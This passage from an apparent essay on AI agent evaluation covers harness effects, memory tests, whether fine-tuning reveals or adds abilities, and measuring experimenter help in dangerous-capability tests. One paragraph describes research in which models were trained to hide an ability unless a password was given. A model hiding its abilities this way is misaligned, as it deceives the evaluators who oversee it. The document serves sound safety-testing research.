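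Studies that report the largest gap they can find have the opposite bias. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a swing of nearly 48 points for one model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and swings of 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on the full benchmark. With enough pairs of harnesses, the largest gap will often come from a pair in which something is broken, like the unreadable tool calls that ruined SWE-Lego's score in OpenCode. Small samples add to the problem. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the ranking of three models on τ-bench changes with the harness, but each score comes from only 15 tasks, so one task is worth almost 7 points.

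A harness can therefore have a small effect on average and still make a large difference for a particular model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the harness explains only 0.3% of the variance, but one of the three models scored about 6 to 7 points lower in one harness than in the other two. That gap matters to someone choosing a harness for that model, and the variance share barely reflects it.

### Opposite conclusions from the same leaderboard

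The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* publishes the accuracy and cost of many models on several benchmarks, usually with both a general harness built on smolagents and one designed for the benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used its results for 18 models and found that differences between harnesses explain more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than differences between models. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch cuts the cost as much as two years of progress would.

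They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, and then checked whether adding the models or the harnesses improved the prediction more. Two features of this method favour the harnesses:

- Most of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each one to that benchmark. A model gets a single effect for all eight benchmarks, and if it is good at coding and bad at browsing, the two average out.
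- Holding cost constant removes part of the advantage of expensive models. This makes sense for a buyer comparing value for money, but not for someone who wants to know what a model can do.

Gundlach and colleagues call their post a first pass and warn that their results depend on using the leaderboard's general harness as the baseline. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance.

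*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses data from the same leaderboard and attributes similar shares of the variation to the harness (1.4% to 4.0%) and the model (1.5% to 3.3%), depending on which of five statistical methods it uses. On GAIA alone, the harness's share ranges from 1.7% to 47%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard has only two harnesses per benchmark and, in most cases, one attempt per task. This probably explains the wide range, because two harnesses are too few to show how much harnesses vary in general, so the estimate depends on each method's assumptions.

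*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three errors in the leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed them within five weeks. In the published results for an airline customer-service benchmark, the general harness trails the specialised one by 13 points on tasks that involve the database. Such a gap looks like an ordinary harness effect, and its size doesn't show whether a measurement error caused part of it. Gundlach and colleagues may have used some of the affected results.

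### The same work for twenty times the tokens

The evidence that harnesses change the cost of a result is stronger. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave agents one routine software job in seven harnesses with five models. The agent had to find an issue in an online repository, create a branch, apply a patch that the researchers supplied, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers then checked the repository instead of relying on the agent's report. The table shows the median number of tokens sent to the model in a completed run:

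| Harness | Runs completed | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 4 of 4 | 14,660 |
| Tau | 4 of 4 | 16,459 |
| Hermes | 7 of 8 | 75,352 |
| Codex | 6 of 8 | 92,639 |
| OpenCode | 7 of 8 | 131,649 |
| Claude Code | 5 of 6 | 260,170 |
| qwen-code | 7 of 8 | 288,808 |

The most expensive harness used 20 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. The models' output varied by a factor of only 1.7, so most of the difference came from what the harness sent to the model each time. Claude Code, for example, includes descriptions of 27 built-in tools in every request, and its prompt has about 22,000 tokens before the task begins, which is more than another harness, pi, used for the entire task. Providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, so the bills differ by less than the token counts.

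The researchers also report a factor of 139 for a model with 27 billion weights, which completed the job with 17,416 tokens in Tau and 2.4 million in Codex. But the Codex run had a catalogue of 44 extra tools, and Tau can't use such catalogues, so the comparison mixes the effects of the harness and the tools, as Starace's ReAct results do. Among runs without the catalogue, the largest gap between harnesses was a factor of 28, though not every harness ran the same models.

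The experiment provides little evidence about reliability. The two cheapest harnesses completed all eight of their runs and the other five completed 32 of 38, a difference that could easily be luck. In a later set of repetitions, Tau failed once in twelve attempts. The job was easy enough for nearly every agent to finish, so the larger harnesses' extra features had little chance to help. A failed run typically used about twice as many tokens as a completed one.

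*SWE-Bench Pro V2* has harder tasks, and there too the harness affected token use more than it affected success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. But GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses, so how many tokens a harness saves depends on the model.

### Testing memory separately

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of memory. Swapping harnesses changes the memory along with everything else, and Liu's memory component is only an instruction to keep track of facts. ARC-AGI-3 showed that retaining an agent's reasoning within a game can matter a great deal, but it didn't test what an agent gains from its work on earlier tasks. An experiment with three conditions could measure this.

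The agent would first work through practice tasks, say 50 bugs in one project, while the harness records every prompt, tool call and result. It would then attempt new bugs in the same project with no memory, with the raw record, or with distilled memory, which is a short set of notes made from the record. The model, tools, instructions and token budget would stay the same in all three conditions. The raw record would probably not fit in the context window, so the agent would need a command to search it, and should have the same command for the notes.

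Suppose the agent fixes 40% of the new bugs without memory, 46% with the raw record and 52% with the notes. Access to past work then adds 6 percentage points, and distilling it into notes adds another 6. If the agent did worse with the notes than with the raw record, the distillation probably lost something useful or introduced a mistake. If it did worse with the raw record than without memory, it may have wasted its budget reading the record.

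*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a way of storing memory that suits this test. One program adds entries to a raw record without changing earlier ones. Another distils the record into a separate store for one stated purpose and labels each item with its origin. Because the raw record is preserved, testers can compare two ways of distilling the same experience. The labels also serve as the log of origins that testers need to separate recruited capacity from supplied help.

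The test needs several precautions:

- The practice tasks must not contain the solutions to the new ones, or the memory becomes an answer key.
- The memory should stay fixed during the test. If the agent keeps adding to it, later bugs benefit from earlier ones and the result depends on their order.
- A fourth condition with irrelevant text of the same length as the notes would show whether a longer prompt affects the score by itself. Liu tried a control of this kind, but appears to have replaced all the components with padding, including the tool instructions. The resulting low score mostly shows that the agent needed those instructions.
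- Running every condition both with and without the search tool for the project's code would reveal an interaction like the 25 points in the invented example. This doubles the number of runs.

The record only has to be distilled into notes once, while searching a long raw record adds to the cost of every task, so the notes may be worth having even if they don't raise the score.

Because all conditions use the same bugs, testers can compare the results bug by bug. Suppose that out of 100 bugs, the agent fixes 12 only with the notes and 4 only without them. The agent scores 8 points higher with the notes, but if the notes made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 13. To be confident in an effect of this size, testers would need a few hundred bugs, or several attempts at each.

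## Whether examples and fine-tuning reveal an ability or add one

Testers can take away an agent's search tool or notes and see how well it does without them. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to isolate because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Suppose a model fixes 5 of 100 bugs, then 60 after a developer fine-tunes it on 500 repaired bugs. These scores alone don't show whether the model learned to fix bugs from the 500 repairs or could already fix them but wrote its patches in a format that the harness rejected.

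The difference matters a great deal for safety. If the weights already contained the ability but the model's ordinary answers didn't show it, somebody with a few examples and little money could probably bring it out. If the ability came from the fine-tuning data, anyone who wants it needs comparable data.

### What a model can already reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) classifies training by its effect on the model's "accessible support", the behaviours the model can already reach. Training elicits a capability if it only makes those behaviours more reliable, and creates one if it expands what the model can reach.

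The paper also warns that the type of training doesn't show whether an ability was elicited or created. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, could teach a programming language that the model has never seen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, might only turn a patch that the model already writes once in twenty attempts into its usual answer.

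This definition needs a cut-off for what counts as "accessible", because the softmax rule gives every token a positive probability, so even a model with random weights could, in principle, write any patch. A patch with a probability of 1 in 100 will turn up within 300 attempts about 95% of the time, while one with a probability of 1 in a million would need about 3 million attempts for the same chance. There is no obvious cut-off between these two probabilities.

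We can still measure how many bits it takes to pick out an answer, as with the choice among 32 patches. Picking one answer from a hundred takes about 6.6 bits, and one from a million takes about 20. Two groups of researchers have extended this idea from single answers to whole tasks.

### Task complexity

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) wanted to clarify an older dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a language model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Post-training, the later stages, mostly teaches it what kind of answer to give. Supporters point out that a thousand examples, a small set of added weights or just a good prompt can make a pre-trained model useful. Critics reply that scores on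 many tasks keep rising with much more training than that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the dispute persists because nobody has defined "knowledge" precisely, so they measure how much information it takes to reach a given score. A task *T* consists of a set of possible questions, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the answers. Its complexity at score *d* is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least *d* on average:

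C(*T*, *d*) = min length(*P*) over all programs *P* that score at least *d* on *T*

For school mathematics at 90%, this program would presumably be very long, since it has to understand English, plan a calculation and carry it out. A program with access to a trained model can leave most of that work to the model. If θ stands for the model's weights, the conditional complexity is

C(*T*, *d* | θ) = min length(*P*) over all *P* that score at least *d* on *T* when given θ

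The information that the model contains about the task is the difference between the two:

I(*T*, *d*; θ) = C(*T*, *d*) − C(*T*, *d* | θ)

In earlier sections, C was the best score within a budget. Here C is the smallest budget, in bits instead of dollars, that reaches a given score, so it describes the same kind of curve with the axes swapped.

The difference can't be negative, because a program can always ignore the model. It also can't be much larger than the compressed size of the model, because a program without access to the model could include a compressed copy of it.

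### Prompts, examples and weights as program length

This definition puts very different kinds of help on a single scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways:

- With prompts, the program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with a description of the task, and places them before every question.
- With training data, the program contains a set of examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
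- With weights, the program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers have already trained, and attaches it to the model.

The model itself compresses the prompts and examples. A text to which it assigns probability *p* takes up about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the same example takes fewer bits with a model that predicts it better. A 200-token solution takes 600 bits with a model that averages three bits per token on it, but only 100 bits with one that averages half a bit.

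An adapter's length is its number of weights times the bits used to store each one. The smallest standard adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights adds 8,192 weights, which take up 16 kilobytes at the usual 16 bits each.

The researchers tested three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without help, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The other tasks were translation from English to French, scored by overlap with a reference translation (BLEU), and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. Some of the results were:

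| Task | Pre-trained model | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Olmo3-32B | 4,358 bits (0.5 KB) | 72.2% |
| School mathematics | Olmo3-32B | 1.2 million bits (151 KB) | 78.4% |
| School mathematics | Olmo3-7B | 5 million bits (625 KB) | 67.6% |
| English to French | Olmo3-7B | 3,992 bits (0.5 KB) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Following instructions | Olmo3-7B | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) | 68.5% |

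The 4,358 bits in the first result equal about 545 characters of plain text. That is far too little to explain how to understand and solve word problems, so the 32-billion-weight model must already have contained most of what it needed. The model received even less help than this total suggests, because the Python script for the prompting methods takes up about 3,700 bits by itself. If a prompt produced this result, as the short length suggests, the prompt accounts for only about 650 bits.

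The next six points took 275 times as many bits, and even the longest programs didn't substantially improve on 78.4%. Both sides of the dispute could find evidence for their view because a little information brings out most of the performance, but improving it slightly further takes much more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose the program length at which adaptation stops being superficial, so they report the whole curve.

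### How post-training shortens the program

They also compared the same models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on school mathematics, whichever program they used. After pre-training, its best score was 67.6%, with a program of 5 million bits. After post-training, the model came close to its own best score with a program of about 10,000 bits. For instruction following, the program length fell from 25 million bits before post-training to about 10,000 after it.

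Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes what the model learned in pre-training accessible again. The short programs show that the post-trained weights contain the ability in an accessible form, but not how it got there, because the program would also have become shorter if post-training had taught the model something entirely new.

The developers of both models had also included training data for these two benchmarks in post-training, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect. The program no longer had to include the examples because the model had already trained on them. The researchers ran two further tasks to separate out the effect of this training data.

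With the best program found, the pre-trained SmolLM3 model scored 58.4% on school mathematics. The post-trained model scored 82.8%, and nobody found a program of any length that got the pre-trained model that high. The comparison of program lengths therefore doesn't cover the last 24 points, some of which may come from a new ability.

### What program length leaves out

No method can compute the shortest program in general, so every length in the table is an upper bound, and a shorter program might do the same thing.

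One of the bounds is probably very loose. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that pre-trained SmolLM3 needs a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score in school mathematics. This is about the size of the model, so the program seems to contain a complete new set of weights. But the training examples take up only about 4 megabytes. A program that contained them and repeated the training should reach about the same score and be less than a thousandth as long. The claim that adapting a pre-trained model can require gigabytes is therefore weakly supported.

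The unconditional complexity, C(*T*, *d*), is even harder to estimate, because someone would have to find a short program that solves the task without any trained model. The researchers don't attempt this, and although they define the information a model contains about a task, they don't measure it.

The programs can also call large libraries for running and training models, and these libraries don't count toward the programs' length. In theory, changing what comes with the machine changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters little for very long programs, but it could easily be larger than 4,358 bits. Comparing programs on the same machine is therefore safer than relying on absolute lengths.

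For safety, the measure's most important omission is the work of finding the program. An adapter may take up only a few kilobytes even though the researchers drew on 395,000 examples to train it. A 128-bit encryption key is also short but hard to guess. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge how much releasing a model's weights would help someone with an unsafe task. For that, it would need a second figure for the data, computation and skill required to find the program, which are part of the one-off cost.

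### Excess Description Length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure what a model learns from a particular set of examples. A tester can calculate their measure from an ordinary training log and a test on new examples, without finding the shortest program.

It builds on a method called prequential coding. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer to which the model assigns probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. They both train their copies on that answer, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next one. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

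The number of bits for each answer is the model's loss on it, measured before the model trains on that example. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress their training data in much the same way, except that their programs must also contain the questions.

Some of Alice's bits don't teach the model anything useful for new questions. Even a fully trained model can't predict every answer perfectly, and Alice has to send the unpredictable part each time. Excess Description Length, or EDL, subtracts this part:

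EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the losses on four examples are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and the final test loss is 0.1 bits. The total is 2.1 bits, four new answers would still cost 0.4 bits, and the EDL is

2.1 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.7 bits

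The model has gained 1.7 bits of information that it can use on new questions.

Random answers show why the subtraction matters. Suppose a developer decides the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. The model can only guess each answer before training on it, so sending them all takes about 1,000 bits. A large model could memorise these answers, but it would still have to guess on new questions, so sending 1,000 new answers would also take about 1,000 bits. The difference, which is the EDL, is about zero however long the training took. It can even be negative if memorising makes the model confidently wrong about new questions.

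### Why one value doesn't settle the question

We can't tell from an EDL of 1.7 bits whether the training revealed an ability or taught one, because a small amount of either can produce that value. Donoway and colleagues look at how the EDL per example changes as the training set grows.

The invented figures below describe two models, each trained separately on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. Both start with a loss of 3 bits and end with about 0.3, so their performance before training and after 1,000 examples is practically the same. Each entry gives the average loss during the first pass through the data, minus the final test loss:

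| Training examples | EDL per example, ability latent | EDL per example, ability absent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 2.95 − 2.90 = 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.35 − 0.29 = 0.06 | 2.20 − 1.00 = 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.295 − 0.288 = 0.007 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |

The model with the latent ability learns nearly everything it needs from the first 10 examples. Its total EDL is 5 bits after 10 examples and only 7 after 1,000, so the EDL added per example falls from the start. The other model learns very little from the first 10 examples, much more per example after 100, and eventually less again. Its total EDL reaches 300 bits.

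Donoway and colleagues explain the initial rise by comparing learning to collecting coupons. If a task involves ten concepts and each example illustrates one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to cover all ten. Until then, the model fails on the missing concepts and its test loss stays high. Examples become more valuable as the model gets close to covering all ten. A model that already has the concepts only has to learn that the task requires them.

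This test is easy to misapply. In the table, both columns decrease as the training set grows from 100 to 1,000 examples, so a tester who skipped the smaller training sets would see the eliciting pattern in both models. The required answer format can also mislead testers, because a model learning a new skill may first learn to begin its answers with "The answer is", which produces a quick early gain that looks like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the loss only on the answer itself.

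Averages can hide a dangerous ability too. If training saves 5 bits on each question about one hazardous technique, but such questions make up 1% of the test, the average gain is 0.05 bits per question. A safety tester would need a separate test set for that technique. The value also depends on the training procedure, including how much the weights change at each step, so comparisons between models need to use the same procedure. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, although developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

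### How much one example can tell a model

Donoway and colleagues explain how a single example can greatly improve performance when a model already has the skill. If a user asks a pre-trained model what 2 + 2 is, "4" is a reasonable response, but so is a remark that this is a simple addition problem. One example shows the model which kind of answer the user wants.

They overstate the point when they claim that the average information an answer gives about the underlying rule can exceed the uncertainty in the answer. This is mathematically impossible, so a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit on average. A single surprising answer can give more. If the model thought "yes" had a probability of 1 in 16, seeing "yes" gives it 4 bits. Most training examples for language models are also whole texts, which can contain far more than one bit, so the explanation still holds despite this mistake.

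### Experiments on eliciting and teaching

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests how much of the gain from training all of a model's weights a developer can get by training only a few, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully trained one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

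At 16 bits each, 100 weights take up 200 bytes and 10,000 take up 20 kilobytes, similar to the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found. As with those programs, the size of a change doesn't show how hard it is to find, because training even 100 weights may still require many examples. The 50% is also a best case, and half of the gap is a small gain if full fine-tuning barely helps.

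Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on EDL with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion weights. In the most convincing one, they first taught the model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. Because they had taught the skill themselves, they knew that the model had it. Teaching it first reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to eliciting. They also shuffled the answers at random, and the EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

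Donoway and colleagues also measured when an adapter becomes too small to match full fine-tuning. When the training mostly elicited an ability, adapters began to fall behind at an EDL of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight. When it taught one, they fell behind only above about 1 bit per weight. For an adapter with a million weights, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits in the first case and more than a million in the second. The researchers don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

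*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and more complex reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

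A simpler test is to give different models the same examples. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. With only 29 solutions, the version with 32 billion weights recovered a substantial part of the reasoning performance, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions improved only slightly or got worse. A model can hardly learn a general ability to reason from 29 solutions, so the largest version must already have had much of it.

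The smaller models got better at predicting solutions they hadn't trained on, but they solved few or no additional problems. They may have learned the style of the solutions without the reasoning. This is a problem for any measure based on loss. The EDL over the full text, for example, would count learning the style as useful information.

### Training without the right answers

Another test is how much a model improves without being given the correct answers. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes methods in which a model labels the training examples itself. The most effective one feeds the model's predictions back to it as worked examples for the next round and makes them logically consistent with one another. With about 2,000 training examples, repeated fine-tuning on these labels recovered 91% to 99% of the gain from fine-tuning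 on correct labels.

Most of that gain can't have come from the correct answers, because the model never saw them. This is strong evidence for a latent ability, although the developers still supplied the questions and required consistency.

The result no longer held with about 30,000 examples, because additional correct labels raised the score more than additional labels the model made itself. The post suggests that larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. If so, the first 2,000 examples mostly reveal an ability and later ones increasingly add to it, even though the task and the kind of training stay the same.

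Researchers can also test elicitation methods on an ability they know a model has. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning was the most dependable method, while prompting worked only on some tasks. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. But these models had fully learned the ability before training suppressed it, and a partly learned ability may respond differently.

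### A matter of degree

The evidence suggests that revealing an ability differs from adding one by degree, with clear cases at either end. A 545-character program that raises a model's score in school mathematics from under 30% to 72% has revealed an ability. A model with random weights stays near 1% whatever anyone adds, because it has no ability to reveal. Between these cases, the number of bits needed rises with the target score, and no threshold separates revealing an ability from adding one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that a smooth S-shaped curve fits the share of the performance gap that a model recovers as researchers train more weights.

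Even a single fact can be partly present in a model before fine-tuning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) start from the observation that language models store biomedical facts with uneven strength. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, they find that a model's latent knowledge of a fact helps predict whether it will acquire that fact through fine-tuning.

Complex abilities are also likely to be mixed. An agent that fixes bugs has to read code, find the fault, write a patch and submit it in the right format. Fine-tuning might teach it the format, make it more reliable at running tests, and introduce it to a software library it has never seen. In that case, there is no single answer to whether the training revealed or added "the ability to fix bugs".

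The developer in the opening example could still learn a lot by repeating the training with 5, 20 and 100 repaired bugs. If training on 5 examples raises the number of bugs fixed from 5 to 50, the original model was probably close to being able to do the job. If the number hardly changes until the model has seen several hundred examples, they probably supplied much of what was missing. Results from smaller training sets depend more on which examples are picked, so the developer should try several selections of each size. Checking whether the original patches failed because of their format would also help.

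A safety tester should not dismiss a result just because training added the ability. An attacker cares about what the training costs and whether the data is available, and a public collection of repaired bugs makes even lengthy training cheap. The first person to train an adapter has to pay for the data, the computation and the failed attempts. If that person then publishes the adapter as a 20-kilobyte file, anyone else with the same model only needs to download it.

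## How to count help from the experimenter

Fine-tuning adds information to the weights before a test. People can also supply information in the task's instructions or during the test, by giving a hint, dividing the task into steps, correcting a mistake or choosing among the actions an agent proposes. Such help is hard to quantify because a hint may contribute almost nothing to the score or most of it.

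### What a hint is worth

*Memphis* (2026) reports a simulated task, based on a model's real-world attempt, in which an agent tries to make lamps from bought parts within a budget. The agent averaged 1.0 lamps per trial without a hint and 9.2 with one. The hint covered where to buy parts, who could wire them, and the fact that phone stands work well but are scarce. It helped most with the stands. Without it, the agent turned down folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with the budget, a decision someone could have corrected with a single "yes".

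General advice can do much less. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), researchers restarted six agents from the same 116 points partway through household tasks. A sentence advising the agents to consider dependencies among the requirements changed their success by between −2.8% and +5.2%. Adding an example, in which a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table, raised one agent's success from 41.7% to 58.3% and another's from 20.8% to 32.1%, but lowered the strongest agent's from 89.7% to 85.3%. Testers should therefore publish the wording of a hint, because readers learn very little from "with a hint" alone.

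A hint can also raise a score without leading to a correct result. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) describes a task in which an agent selects channels by cost and exposure and is scored on the checkpoints it passes. The agent scored 0.31 alone and 0.62 when the testers gave it the correct population data. When they instead suggested the right algorithm, it scored 0.85, but its answer was wrong because it still used its own faulty data.

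### From whole runs to single actions

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure help on a single scale, in bits, so that they could estimate an agent's chance of completing a task alone even if it had never done so in a test. A talk about this work, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, explains that a developer would like to know in advance when a model will pass a dangerous-capability test. Repeated failures don't show whether models are getting closer to passing, but the number of bits of help they need might fall gradually from one model to the next.

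Their procedure has four stages. Testers move on to the next one when the previous one gives no usable estimate:

1. **End-to-end runs.** The agent attempts the whole task several times, and the estimate is the share of attempts that succeed.
2. **Milestones.** The testers divide the task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. They start the agent at each step as though it had completed the earlier ones, then multiply the success rates.
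3. **Expert choice**, or "expert best-of-N". At every turn, the harness samples *N* possible actions and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to them. A human expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress.
4. **A human solution.** The testers write a solution themselves and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of its actions. This is only one of many possible solutions, so the result may be far below the agent's true chance.

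The tasks included setting up an email account, installing a model and creating a Bitcoin wallet. A public version of the tests, the UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, uses the expert only for milestones that the agent has failed ten times, and samples 16 actions per turn.

Testers can save a lot of testing by measuring each milestone separately. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent completes each 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average. If the testers do 100 full runs, they have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. If they instead make 100 attempts at each milestone, they can expect about five successes on each. The total amount of testing is roughly the same, since each attempt covers only part of the task.

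The talk also reports that in 2024, scores on most of DeepMind's tests rose by about 20% between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were two or three months apart. A few weeks of deliberate elicitation then added roughly another 30%, so the testers' work may have mattered as much as the new model.

### The charge for a choice

When the expert chooses the *i*-th action on the list, the agent is charged log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits. The charge follows the same rule as the compressed prompts and answers in the previous section: log₂(1/*q*) bits for something that had probability *q*. Phuong and colleagues assumed in advance that the expert would choose position *i* with probability

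*q*(*i*) = 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) = 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1)

On an endless list, these probabilities add up to 1, because the sum (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … cancels except for the first term. Putting *q*(*i*) into the rule gives the charge:

log₂(1/*q*(*i*)) = log₂(*i*(*i* + 1))

Suppose an expert guides an agent through the search-page repair in four turns, choosing the first, first, third and second actions. The total charge is

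log₂ 2 + log₂ 2 + log₂ 12 + log₂ 6 = 1 + 1 + 3.58 + 2.58 = 8.17 bits

(after rounding), and the implied chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/288

If the repair follows a milestone that the agent completes half the time, the estimate for the whole task is half of 1 in 288, or 1 in 576.

These numbers depend on the assumed probabilities, which nobody measured. If *q*(*i*) were 1/2^*i*, the same four choices would amount to 7 bits, or a 1 in 128 chance. If all 16 positions were equally likely, they would amount to 16 bits, or 1 in 65,536.

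The bit counts also depend on the expert. A programmer who didn't see the point of the third action and chose the fifth would add 4.9 bits for that turn, not 3.58.

### Comparing the estimates with the true rates

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten short tasks where the true success rate was known. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo for the others, with 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. For expert choice, they averaged three runs, with ten sampled actions per turn.

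The table gives six of the ten tasks, in percent. The last column is an alternative method that the researchers proposed, explained below.

| Task | True success rate | Milestones | Expert choice | Completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96 | 95 | 0.4 | 98 |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91 | 56 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Following clues through folders | 79 | 39 | 0.4 | 37 |
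| Scripts for the Collatz sequence | 76 | 67 | 14 | 65 |
| Calculations with a Fibonacci number | 29 | 25 | 2 | 37 |
| Editing and running a program twice | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The milestone method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the agent had completed every milestone in order, with the measured rate falling outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. When only the final answer counted, as in the table, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were too low. Agents found solutions that skipped a milestone or took a different route. For instance, one milestone required a speed in kilometres per hour, but the agent worked in marathons per hour.

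Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural order, so the error would probably be larger on ordinary work. In a large codebase with several faults, for example, an agent can often start with any of them.

The starting point for a milestone can also help the agent. In the task of editing and running a program twice, the agent passed the first milestone in only 7 of 100 attempts, and its solutions were poor. Starting the second milestone from those solutions gave the 0.1% estimate in the table. Starting it from a solution written by a person raised the estimate to 4.3%. The true rate for completing both milestones in order was 1%, so the first starting point made the estimate too low and the second made it too high.

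### Why easy steps cost too much

The expert-choice estimates were too low on every task and showed little relation to the true rates. An agent that doubled numbers correctly in 96% of runs received an estimate of 0.4%.

Højmark and colleagues trace this to the weight that the method gives to each choice. In importance sampling, a statistical technique for studying rare events, researchers make the event more common and then correct for having done so. If an action *x* has probability *p*(*x*) when the agent acts alone and *q*(*x*) when the expert chooses, the correct weight is

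*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

On an easy step, almost anything the agent does makes progress, so the weight should be close to 1, but the method's weight is 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is at most 1/2. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of ten steps would complete all ten about 60% of the time, but the method's estimate can't exceed 1 in 1,024.

No other conversion formula could recover the success rate from the bits alone, because tasks that need the same number of bits can have very different success rates. Suppose an easy task needs 3 bits and a hard one needs 20. Adding 17 trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", at one bit each would bring it to 20 bits as well, but it would still be easy.

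This method can also count too little help. If the only useful action is first on the list, it counts as one bit of help even if the agent would rarely choose it. The total is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the agent could do alone.

The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of expert choice, because Phuong and colleagues intended the method only for steps that an agent almost never completes, not for a task with a 96% success rate. On the hardest of the ten tasks, the estimated success rate was 0.8% and the true rate was 3%, a much smaller error than on the other tasks. But hard tasks also contain easy steps, and a long one may contain dozens, so the criticism still applies to the tasks the method was designed for.

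### Counting the actions that would have worked

The researchers' alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio, has the expert count how many of the sampled actions would make progress. The agent then continues from the best one. If 9, 10, 3 and 8 out of 10 actions would work in four successive turns, the estimate is roughly

0.9 × 1.0 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216

or about 22%. Trivial steps now cost almost nothing, because nearly all the sampled actions succeed.

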